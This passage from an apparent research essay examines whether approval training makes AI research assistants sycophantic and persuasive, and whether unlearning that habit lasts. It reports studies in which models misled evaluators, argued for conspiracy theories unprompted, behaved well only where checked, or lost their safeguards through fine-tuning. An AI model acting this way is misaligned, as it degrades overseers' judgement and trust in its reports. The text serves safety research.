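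This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison between stages, and it shows that changing the reward changes sycophancy. It also fits the finding that most of the behaviour has another source, since inappropriate agreement stayed near 37 per cent even when the rubric rewarded the opposite of the chosen value. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected them to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The judge was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how much human raters would have changed the trained model's sycophancy.

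Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human choices between two answers. In one set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. In the other two sets, the difference was 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference was harmless, because raters favoured agreement with users who were right. Raters differed most over users who were wrong. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. These results suggest that developers can weaken the pressure to agree by changing who rates the answers and what they ask raters to consider.

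### How persuasion differs from sycophancy

None of these studies measured persuasion, which is how far the model changes what the user believes. Sycophancy is the model's tendency to shift toward the user's view. If a chemist wrongly believes that a catalyst works and the assistant agrees, the assistant is sycophantic, but it has not changed the chemist's belief. If the assistant talks the chemist out of a correct belief, it is persuasive without being sycophantic. The same round of training could even make a model less sycophantic and more persuasive, if the model learns to argue for its own view.

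Sycophancy and persuasion can also coincide. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, supportive replies made people surer that they had been right in a dispute. But a sycophancy score doesn't measure whether an assistant can make a wrong answer look right, which is what matters to someone checking its research. The growth in firmness may be more relevant here than the growth in agreement, because people catch fewer errors in assertive answers. This is only a possibility, since Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers, not the tone of the prose.

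If the figures in the disputed human study by Wen and colleagues are right, the fine-tuned model often made misleading arguments even before RLHF, and RLHF made them considerably more common.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of opinion directly. In the study, 835 people in the United States gave their opinions before and after reading short texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and three groups read texts by successive versions of a model with 8 billion parameters. The first version was trained on conspiracy texts, the second also had supervised training on persuasive arguments, and the third had preference optimisation after both.

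The supervised training increased persuasion by 0.30 standard deviations. If changes of opinion were normally distributed, a random reader of the trained version would change their opinion more than a random reader of the earlier version about 58 per cent of the time. Preference optimisation added only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

This small and uncertain result doesn't show that preference optimisation has no effect. With about 175 people in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from −0.18 to 0.24, and the upper end is not far below the effect of supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues likewise note that the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish equivalence. Both stages also used the same source of arguments, so the model may have already learned most of what it could from them during supervised training. The preference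 stage did not use approval ratings, so the experiment tests the method more than the objection.

Other reasons for caution are that the study was not preregistered and its data violated assumptions of the planned statistical analysis. GPT-4's personalised texts also changed opinions no more than the neutral ones did, which conflicts with other research and raises doubts about how sensitive the measurement was. The main finding is still useful because it shows that a developer can make a model more persuasive just by giving it persuasive text to imitate, which means training on human approval is one of several sources of the skill.

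Example answers can also teach a model to persuade, so approval training isn't the only cause, and replacing it won't eliminate the problem. This partly weakens the objection's fourth premise but strengthens its conclusion.

### How a small remainder grows back

Suppose now that a developer removes most of a persuasive style from a model and then resumes training on approval. In the earlier example of polished answers, the style started at 30 per cent and earned 1 extra point of reward. If p is the share of polished answers at the start and β is the optimisation pressure, the exact solution gives

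share after training = p × exp(β) / (1 − p + p × exp(β))

The table shows what happens when the developer first cuts polished answers to 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent, or removes them.

| Polished share before approval training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no removal) | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 3% | 8% | 38% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even if a test straight after removal finds that only 3 per cent of answers are polished, strong pressure makes most answers polished again. More thorough removal helps, but each tenfold cut in the remaining share adds only 2.3 units to the pressure needed to bring polish back to half of all answers. That pressure is about 3.5 if the share starts at 3 per cent, 6.9 if it starts at 0.1 per cent and 13.8 if it starts at one in a million. The style is certain not to return only if removal cuts its share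 to zero.

Ordinary language models give every possible sequence of words some probability, however small, so none of them meets that condition exactly. A developer can approach the limit in the bottom row of the table but not reach it.

A very small remainder may still be safe in practice, because the formula counts every answer the model could write, while training rewards only the answers it does write. If training uses 160,000 sampled answers and one answer in a million is polished, there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least one of the sampled answers will be polished.

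Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. It treats polish as something an answer either has or lacks, but persuasive writing combines many habits, such as sounding certain, leaving out awkward results and anticipating doubts. A model that has lost the full style may still show each habit on its own. Approval training can reward these habits separately until they appear together, so the full style can return even if the model never used it at the start. The formula also leaves out spread between topics. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so rewarding confident prose about chemistry may change how it writes about statistics.

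The reward may not stay at 1 point either. Raters may learn to distrust a polished style after it misleads them, which would lower the reward. But if the removal weakened an assistant's explanations as well as its manipulation, raters might value the few remaining clear answers more, which would raise it. The percentages show why a low rate after removal is poor evidence that persuasion will remain rare, but they are not a forecast because the reward could change.

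### Persuasion that nobody requested

Researchers have begun to test whether persuasive habits spread from one subject to another. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on arguments about harmless topics, after removing every argument that used deception. They then gave it conversations with a simulated user who doubted some claim, without instructing it to persuade anyone. An AI judge recorded how often the model tried to persuade the user of the claim, whether or not the attempt would have succeeded.

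| Kind of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial question | 78% | 77% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful act | 0% | 4% |

The training data contained no conspiracy theories or harmful content, but after training the model argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often. It had usually given balanced replies before, but now it often took one side. It seems to have learned a general habit of advocacy, as well as particular arguments. A research assistant might learn the same habit from scientific papers and grant applications, because their authors are also arguing for a conclusion. Nobody has tested this, and papers usually include a discussion of their limitations, which the arguments in the experiment may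 have lacked.

Chang and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. They used directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and one built from examples of persuasion. None reliably increased attempts to persuade. If researchers can't increase persuasion by adding a single direction, they may also struggle to reduce it by subtracting one. This is an inference that the experiment didn't test, though, and steering did clearly change sycophancy in two of the three models that Yang and colleagues studied.

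The results come from one small model and one training dataset, and no person checked the AI judge's decisions. The score also missed attempts to argue against a claim, so a model that started debunking conspiracy theories more forcefully would not have scored higher. Because the score counted attempts rather than successes, a model that argued constantly but clumsily may have changed fewer minds than its score suggested.

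### Why a tendency is harder to unlearn than a fact

Unlearning means removing knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* distinguishes knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, from tendencies, such as being dishonest or manipulative. Even knowledge is hard to remove. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test for whether removal has worked. Experimenters try to remove a set of facts unrelated to one another, then teach the model some of them again. If the others come back too, the model had only stopped using them.

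After this retraining, none of the methods the experimenters tried came close to halving the model's accuracy on facts learned in pretraining. The essay concludes that existing methods are more like training a model to refuse than like removing what it knows. Once the experimenters had corrected an error in the dataset, the methods did seem to work on invented birthdays taught to the models by fine-tuning, so knowledge that a model acquires late may be easier to remove. Much of what a model knows about people comes from pretraining and would therefore be harder to remove.

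The check is hard to apply to persuasion. It depends on the facts being unrelated, so that teaching a model the year of one battle doesn't help it with the year of another. The experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that persuasion on one topic is related to persuasion on another. If a model no longer tries to persuade and an experimenter trains it to argue about fruit juice, it may start arguing about conspiracy theories too. The experimenter couldn't tell whether the old habit had remained in the model or the model had learned a new one.

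Removing the tendency without damaging related abilities is also hard. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on several hundred small experiments, describes how making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget, about 75 per cent as strongly, that Rome is the capital of Italy. The model seems to have lost part of what it knew about the word "capital". Training that makes persuasive answers less likely could similarly damage abilities that good explanations need, such as putting evidence in order and foreseeing what a reader will misunderstand. According to the report, tendencies will probably be harder to separate from general abilities than facts are.

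The paper reports better results from changing a model's weights only where the change needed for forgetting didn't conflict with the change needed to preserve other abilities. A first trial on a tendency, making threats, also looked promising. But further training could still bring the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly than with the older method.

Some of the skill may be easier to remove than the rest. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* lists known persuasion strategies among the information worth deleting, except from models that work on defences against persuasion. A model without these strategies would have to work them out again, and someone who reads its written reasoning might notice. But according to the essay, unlearning can't stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use, or from rediscovering what it has lost or learning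 it again from the conversation.

Persuasion by selective evidence belongs to the first group. An assistant needs to know which results support a hypothesis and which count against it, and that knowledge is enough to let it leave out the second kind. A conversation can also supply what the weights lack. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training. That result concerns sycophancy, but removing persuasion from the weights alone would leave the assistant open to the same kind of influence from the user's words.

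### Removal before, during or after approval training

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* recommends removing unwanted tendencies before reinforcement learning begins. It argues that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, so a model that never tries to deceive will never be rewarded for deceiving. This agrees with the covariance theorem and with the bottom row of the table on polished answers.

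If removal is incomplete and always has the same proportional effect on the odds of a polished answer, it doesn't matter whether it comes before or after approval training. Approval training multiplies those odds by exp(β), or about 20 at pressure β = 3. A removal that cuts polished answers from 30 to 3 per cent divides the odds by about 14. With both applied, an assistant that starts at 30 per cent polished answers ends at 38 per cent in either order.

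Removing the persuasive style after approval training has a practical advantage, though, because the developer can measure the final model and keep working until the style appears in only 3 per cent of answers. A developer who removes it beforehand has to guess how much will return. But the advantage lasts only until the next update. Later removal also has to change far more of what the assistant writes, because approval training raises the share of answers with the style from 30 to 90 per cent, and this increases the risk of damaging the assistant's explanations.

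A developer could also counter persuasion during approval training. Shapira and colleagues derive the policy that stays closest to the ordinary result of RLHF without being more sycophantic than the starting model. Applying the same limit to polish would hold it at 3 per cent after a removal, if the developer could measure polish accurately in every answer. In the simple example, a 1-point penalty on polished answers would do this by cancelling the reward for polish.

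In the discussion below *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a commenter described what can go wrong depending on when developers train against a bad tendency. If they do it first, later unrelated training may wear the effect away. If they do it during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to behave well only where its behaviour is easy to check. If they do it last, the model may lose the obvious forms of the tendency and keep the subtle ones. The commenter considered all three options acceptable and doubted that unlearning would do better than penalising bad behaviour wherever developers can recognise it.

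The second of these risks closely resembles what happened in the experiments with simulated users, where the assistant learned to give harmful advice only to the small group who would reward it. A research assistant might similarly drop its persuasive habits in mathematics, where they would be detected and penalized, and keep them in questions about experimental design. The commenter's first worry is most relevant to the objection because it doesn't depend on approval. Any later training, including training on verifiable rewards, might gradually undo the removal.

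A brief search found no experiment in which researchers removed persuasion from a model, resumed approval training and then measured whether the skill returned. The closest evidence comes from attempts to restore unlearned facts and from the small trial with threats. In those tests, researchers retrained the model on what they had removed, which is a more direct way to bring it back than rewarding answers that people like. Theory and these related experiments support the claim that removal will not last, but nobody has shown it for persuasion.

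Such an experiment would not need a large model. Researchers could remove persuasion from two copies of an assistant, then train one on approval and the other on verifiable rewards for the same number of steps. A third copy, with its persuasion intact, would go through the same approval training for comparison. At intervals, people with limited time would judge wrong answers from each copy, and the researchers would record how many they accepted. If acceptance rose for the approval-trained copy with persuasion removed but not for the copy trained on verifiable rewards, the objection would be right about the cause. If it rose by the same amount for both, the removal would be fragile, and a developer would have to test it again after every update, whatever the reward.

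## Telling clear explanation from manipulation

A developer who wants to remove manipulation from an assistant but keep its explanations needs a better measure than how many people changed their minds. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria for manipulation. These work well enough on obvious cases, but many of a research assistant's answers are harder to classify.

### Four criteria for manipulation

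Philosophers often describe manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as a subliminal advertisement does. An assistant that defends a method with forty separate claims only partly fits this description. Each claim appeals to the reader's reason, but hardly anyone will check all forty, and a reader may take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong. The description can also cover harmless writing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a definition based on bypassed deliberation might include a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

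Other definitions require the influence to be hidden. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call this the most influential view but give guilt trips as a counterexample, since the target often knows what is happening. An assistant that kept mentioning how much computing time a scientist's doubts had used up would be applying pressure openly. Franklin and colleagues still regard covertness as a useful proxy, because more covert influence tends to be more manipulative.

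Intent is difficult to establish in a machine. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. An assistant that leaves out failed runs only because such reports scored better in training may never plan anything, but it still misleads its readers. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists whenever a behaviour increases the reward in training, so this assistant did have one. Incentives are not a reliable criterion either, because a model may never discover manipulation that would be rewarded, or may copy manipulation from its training text without any reward for it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers looking for intent outside the system, in its designers, its users or the effects that someone could have foreseen, as in negligence. Foreseeability suits approval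 training fairly well, because developers can now read published evidence of its effects.

The remaining criterion is harm, which for a research assistant mostly means harm to the reader's judgement. Suppose an assistant summarises ten experiments on a catalyst, of which six worked and four failed. The summary describes the six accurately and omits the rest. Every sentence is true, and if the catalyst does work in most conditions, so is the reader's main conclusion. But the reader is too confident and doesn't know when the catalyst fails. The reader is probably better informed than with no summary, but worse informed than with a complete one, so whether the summary is harmful depends on which comparison we choose.

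Economists study this kind of influence as Bayesian persuasion. A sender decides what information a receiver will get, and the receiver knows how the sender decided and draws the correct conclusions. Suppose that 30 per cent of a laboratory's candidate methods work, and that the laboratory adopts any method with at least an even chance of working. An assistant chooses how to test the candidates and reports every result truthfully. If all the working methods pass the test and no others do, the laboratory adopts 30 per cent of the candidates. If the assistant chooses a laxer test that three in seven of the other methods also pass, then 60 per cent of the candidates pass, half of those work, and the laboratory adopts them all. The laxer test doubles the number of adoptions, even though every report is true and the laboratory knows how lax the test is.

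In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used this theory to train a 3-billion-parameter model. They rewarded it for moving a simulated reader towards a chosen position, whether or not the position was true. The model became much more persuasive, and the gains carried over to other simulated readers. The experiment shows that developers can train a small model to persuade by choosing what to disclose. All the readers in training were language models, so how well the same strategies would work on scientists is still unknown from this experiment.

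### A test based on what readers accept

Researchers can measure harm to readers' judgement without first settling what a model intended. They need a set of claims they know to be true or false, and readers who don't know which are which. They can then test whether the assistant's communication raises acceptance of the true claims more than acceptance of the false ones.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. Before the assistant is trained on human approval, a reader accepts 80 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones. After training, the reader accepts 90 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones.

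| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| False claims accepted | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All claims accepted | 60% | 78% |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 80% | 69% |
| Claims judged correctly | 76% | 70% |

A developer who measured only approval would see a gain of 18 points. Two thirds of that gain comes from false claims. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured are half of the test for telling explanation from manipulation. The other half is the acceptance of true claims, which an explanation should increase.

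Both rates can also rise because a reader has become more trusting, without becoming any worse at spotting errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates trust from discernment. It measures discernment as

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example, d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.03. A reader with the original discernment who had merely become trusting enough to accept 90 per cent of true claims would have accepted about 47 per cent of false ones. Greater trust therefore explains about 17 points of the 30-point rise in false acceptances, and poorer discernment explains the other 13.

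More trust can improve a reader's judgments if the assistant is accurate enough. Suppose that 90 per cent of the claims are true instead of 60, and that the reader's acceptance rates change as before. The share of claims judged correctly now rises from 79 to 85 per cent. As assistants become more accurate, a laboratory's scientists could reach better conclusions overall while becoming worse at catching the remaining errors. The laboratory would notice this decline only if it separately measured how often they accepted false claims.

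The test has several limitations. It needs known answers, so researchers can apply it to past results or planted errors but not directly to open questions. It also needs a baseline, such as a neutral summary of the same evidence. The claims tested have to include the overall conclusion, because a selective summary may contain only true sentences. The test also measures only effects, so a threat that frightened someone into a correct belief would pass.

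Researchers can partly fix this last problem by making the same system argue for both true and false conclusions. A convincing derivation of a false theorem is hard to write, but flattery works about as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. If a technique is equally persuasive in both cases, it probably isn't helping readers judge what is true.

### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

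*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this design. In the main study, which involved 1,242 people, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

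Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when that answer was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent. Claude's advantage over humans was therefore about three times as large for wrong answers as for right ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 66 per cent of the answers that people accepted from Claude were correct, compared with 71 per cent for human persuaders.

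People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones differed less between Claude and a human than these figures suggest. A rough calculation from the averages puts d′, a measure of that ability, at 1.31 with Claude and 1.42 with a human. So about six of the ten extra points in acceptance of wrong answers came from people being more willing to go along with Claude in general. Acceptance of right answers had less room to rise, because people accepted them most of the time from anyone.

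The quiz takers must have known some answers already, so they often needed no persuasion to agree with a correct suggestion. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared them with people who took the quiz alone, and found that truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy and deceptive persuasion lowered it. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. A research assistant might not make people as cautious, because it would be wrong far less often than Claude, which had to argue for the wrong answer half the time in this experiment.

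### Facts as the main lever of persuasion

What makes an assistant persuasive determines how much explanation a developer would lose by removing persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a model tried to persuade them of it in conversation.

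The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the other, they trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidates. On open Llama models, choosing replies this way added 2.3 points of persuasion, while imitation added a negligible 0.3. The reward model raised a small Llama from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

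These results reverse the pattern that Dalmiere and colleagues found, in which supervised training produced nearly all of the effect. Differences in the data or in the models' existing abilities may explain the reversal. Neither experiment used approval as the reward, and rewarding changed opinions trains persuasion more directly than rewarding a thumbs-up.

Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views first did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Tailoring the conversation to personal information added only 0.4 points on average. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with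 about 0.3 points of opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between experimental conditions.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, which agreed well with professional human checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Choosing replies with the reward model also lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points, without a clear gain in persuasion.

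In the most persuasive conditions, the models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conditions. People in the most persuasive conversations therefore received roughly three times as many accurate claims as the average and seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether this left them better informed depends on whether they could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

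The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across conditions, a larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of producing so many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

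*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the later study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, supports the importance of facts but is less reassuring about whether listeners respond to accuracy. Its revised version reports that limiting the AI to human speed and message length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent.

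Participants seemed largely unable to screen out the inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If ratings reflect that feeling, training on them would reward both kinds of claim about equally.

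Limiting the AI changed both the speed and length of its messages, and slower messages may also have given people more time to think of objections. Coaching the debaters was another test of the theory. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. But at 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain was only about half a point, which the experiment could easily have missed.

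Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude had an advantage in their quiz because its style was more confident. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in the 2026 data and found that the AI systems used fewer words of emphasis than the human persuaders, but also hedged less. Adjusting for these features did not reduce the AI's advantage. Style may still matter more in a quiz, where a persuader can do little except sound certain.

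When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is somewhat reassuring for politics but less so for a laboratory, where someone may approve a model for release the same afternoon they read the assistant's report.

### Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

Political positions rarely have an agreed right answer, so these studies can check individual claims but not the conclusions they support. Conspiracy theories are more useful here because most are false. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether AI could also increase that belief (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026).

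In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. A model then argued for or against each participant's theory, and participants rated their belief on a 100-point scale before and after. The first three experiments used GPT-4o with different safeguards and instructions.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for | Belief change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
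|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people on average about as far towards a theory as away from it. By the standard of the acceptance test, its conversations were not helping people judge. However, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it in the first experiment, where 16 per cent of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

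People also preferred the version that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the version that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would reward the misleading conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants preferred the misleading version partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so arguing against one also meant questioning their judgement.

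Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and left its arguments against them about as effective as before. Part of the reduction occurred because GPT-4o didn't try to support the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it once it began to present accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was still 64 per cent of the standard model's.

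It did this mostly with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using truths to create a false impression. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context or place two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Checking each sentence wouldn't expose this, so a developer who rewards accurate sentences may still get the selective summary of the catalyst experiments.

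The damage was reversible, at least in the short term. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This result is encouraging for methods that show readers both sides, such as debate. But the correcting model knew which claims were false, and nobody could provide that correction for a research question that is still open.

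Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with any of the four models tested, though three of them changed private belief considerably in both directions. A laboratory might therefore learn more by asking scientists which of an assistant's conclusions they would put their names to than by asking which they find convincing.

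### Whether to remove persuasion or dishonesty

If people are persuaded mostly by factual claims, a developer can't make an AI much less persuasive without also removing information. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, its ratings fell by almost 12 points out of 100 both for how much people felt they had learned and for the strength of its arguments. Its ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell only about half as much. A research assistant made less persuasive in the same way would lose what scientists most want from it. Some of the drop in how much people felt they had learned may not be a real loss, since they felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims.

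The instruction to be accurate was more selective. It weakened arguments for false theories and barely affected arguments against them, which suits a developer who wants to preserve clear explanation. This favours aiming for honesty rather than trying to reduce persuasion, because an honest assistant that is very good at convincing people of true things would be very useful.

But in these experiments GPT-4o could usually tell which claims about well-known conspiracy theories were true, an advantage that a research assistant often lacks. If an assistant is wrong about whether a new safety method works, it has no better knowledge to correct the error, so it can pass any test of honesty and still argue persuasively for its mistaken view. Weakening its persuasive ability would help in such cases.

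Removing persuasion is also partly a precaution against dishonest assistants. A developer who relies on honesty alone has to establish that the assistant is honest, including when it has a reason not to be. If the developer is wrong, the assistant will be both dishonest and persuasive. Removing persuasion would limit the damage, provided the removal had worked.

Honesty is still the better first target for most research, as long as it covers the selection of evidence as well as individual sentences. A developer could require an assistant to report how many experiments it ran, which results it left out and what evidence counts most strongly against its conclusion. Someone with access to the logs can check the first two. Weakening persuasion makes most sense for questions where nobody can check the answer. Readers are unlikely to be able to judge a long, fact-filled case there, so they lose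 less if the assistant states its conclusion plainly without pressing it.

### Ability and willingness

An assistant that doesn't persuade people may be unable to, or training may have made it unwilling. A developer who sees little persuasion in ordinary use won't know which, and only inability protects people if the assistant's behaviour later changes.

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured models' willingness to persuade separately from their success. Their test, developed at the safety research organisation FAR.AI with university colleagues, instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to murder. Another model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, and its decisions matched those of human labellers 84 per cent of the time.

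Every model tried to persuade users of the harmless statements, and many also argued for plainly harmful acts. GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 such topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Kowal and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards. Its rate of attempts across five kinds of serious harm rose from between 48 and 91 per cent to between 93 and 100 per cent, so a model's reluctance offers little protection against a user who can remove it by fine-tuning.

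A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses on extreme topics may still comply on milder ones. When Costello and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories, it did so in 97 per cent of conversations.

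GPT-5.2 could clearly still change people's minds, but it was usually unwilling to argue for the conspiracy theory. In the same experiment, it did so in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and on average participants' belief fell by 14 points. By contrast, the standard version of GPT-4o was already willing to argue for conspiracy theories, so removing its safeguards had no clear effect on how far it moved people's beliefs.

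Approval training could make an assistant more inclined to press a conclusion and make its arguments more effective when it does. The FAR.AI test would detect only some of this, because it measures whether a model obeys an explicit instruction to persuade, which a research assistant would not have. The assistant's developers would need to watch for one-sided advocacy in ordinary answers, as Chang and colleagues did with simulated users.

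To find out whether an assistant has lost the ability to persuade, a developer has to test a copy that is trying to persuade. The developer could fine-tune the copy until it no longer refuses, have it argue for correct and incorrect answers to questions with known solutions, and record how many of each its readers accept. If they accepted few of the wrong answers, the developer would have removed the ability itself. The readers would need to include people who know the field, since such people will oversee the assistant. They would also need to see whole projects, not only single messages. In the lax test example, every message reports a result accurately, but the persuasion lies in the choice of test.

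## Rewarding verified results instead of approval

A developer who finds that an assistant can still persuade people of wrong answers could either try again to remove that skill or stop rewarding it. If the reward depends on a test, a proof checker or an experiment, convincing people does not increase it. Wen and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their study of paid evaluators and got quite different results on their two tasks.

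### Training on correct answers

In the reading task, the model now earned a reward only for choosing the right answer. In the programming task, it earned a reward only if its program passed every test for the problem. Evaluators then judged the new models' answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the original rewards.

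On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched the truth more closely. On the reading questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

The tasks differ in how much of the answer affects the reward. In the programming task, the evaluator reads and runs the same code that the tests checked, so a change that helps the code pass those tests will often help it pass the evaluator's tests too. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which of two options the model chose. The model wrote its argument after choosing, so the argument could not change the reward, and training did little to improve it.

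The covariance theorem gives the same result. Suppose half the model's answers are correct, and it writes a clear argument for 50 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It then writes a clear argument for 40 per cent of all its answers. If training raises the share of correct answers to 70 per cent without changing how the model argues for either kind, that figure rises only to 44 per cent.

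The lower false positive rate on the reading questions also may not mean that evaluators found more mistakes. Evaluators rated their confidence on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and the researchers counted an answer as approved only if the confidence was above 50. An evaluator who chose "unsure" about a wrong answer therefore avoided a false positive without finding the mistake. By the acceptance test for explanations, a good argument should also make readers more willing to accept correct answers, but these arguments apparently had little such effect.

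Part of the weakness may come from the set-up. Chandna and colleagues later found that the code for this task cut off most of each story. If the experiment in the appendix used the same shortened stories, the model often had no real evidence to quote. In that case, a model that could read the whole story might have argued better without any reward for doing so.

The programming task shows that an automatic reward can still teach a model to mislead. In the main experiment, the reward for programs came from the two easiest tests rather than human judgment, yet evaluators accepted more of the wrong programs after training. Like a hurried reader, two simple tests cover only the obvious cases. Replacing people with automated tests therefore helps only if the tests check more thoroughly than the people did.

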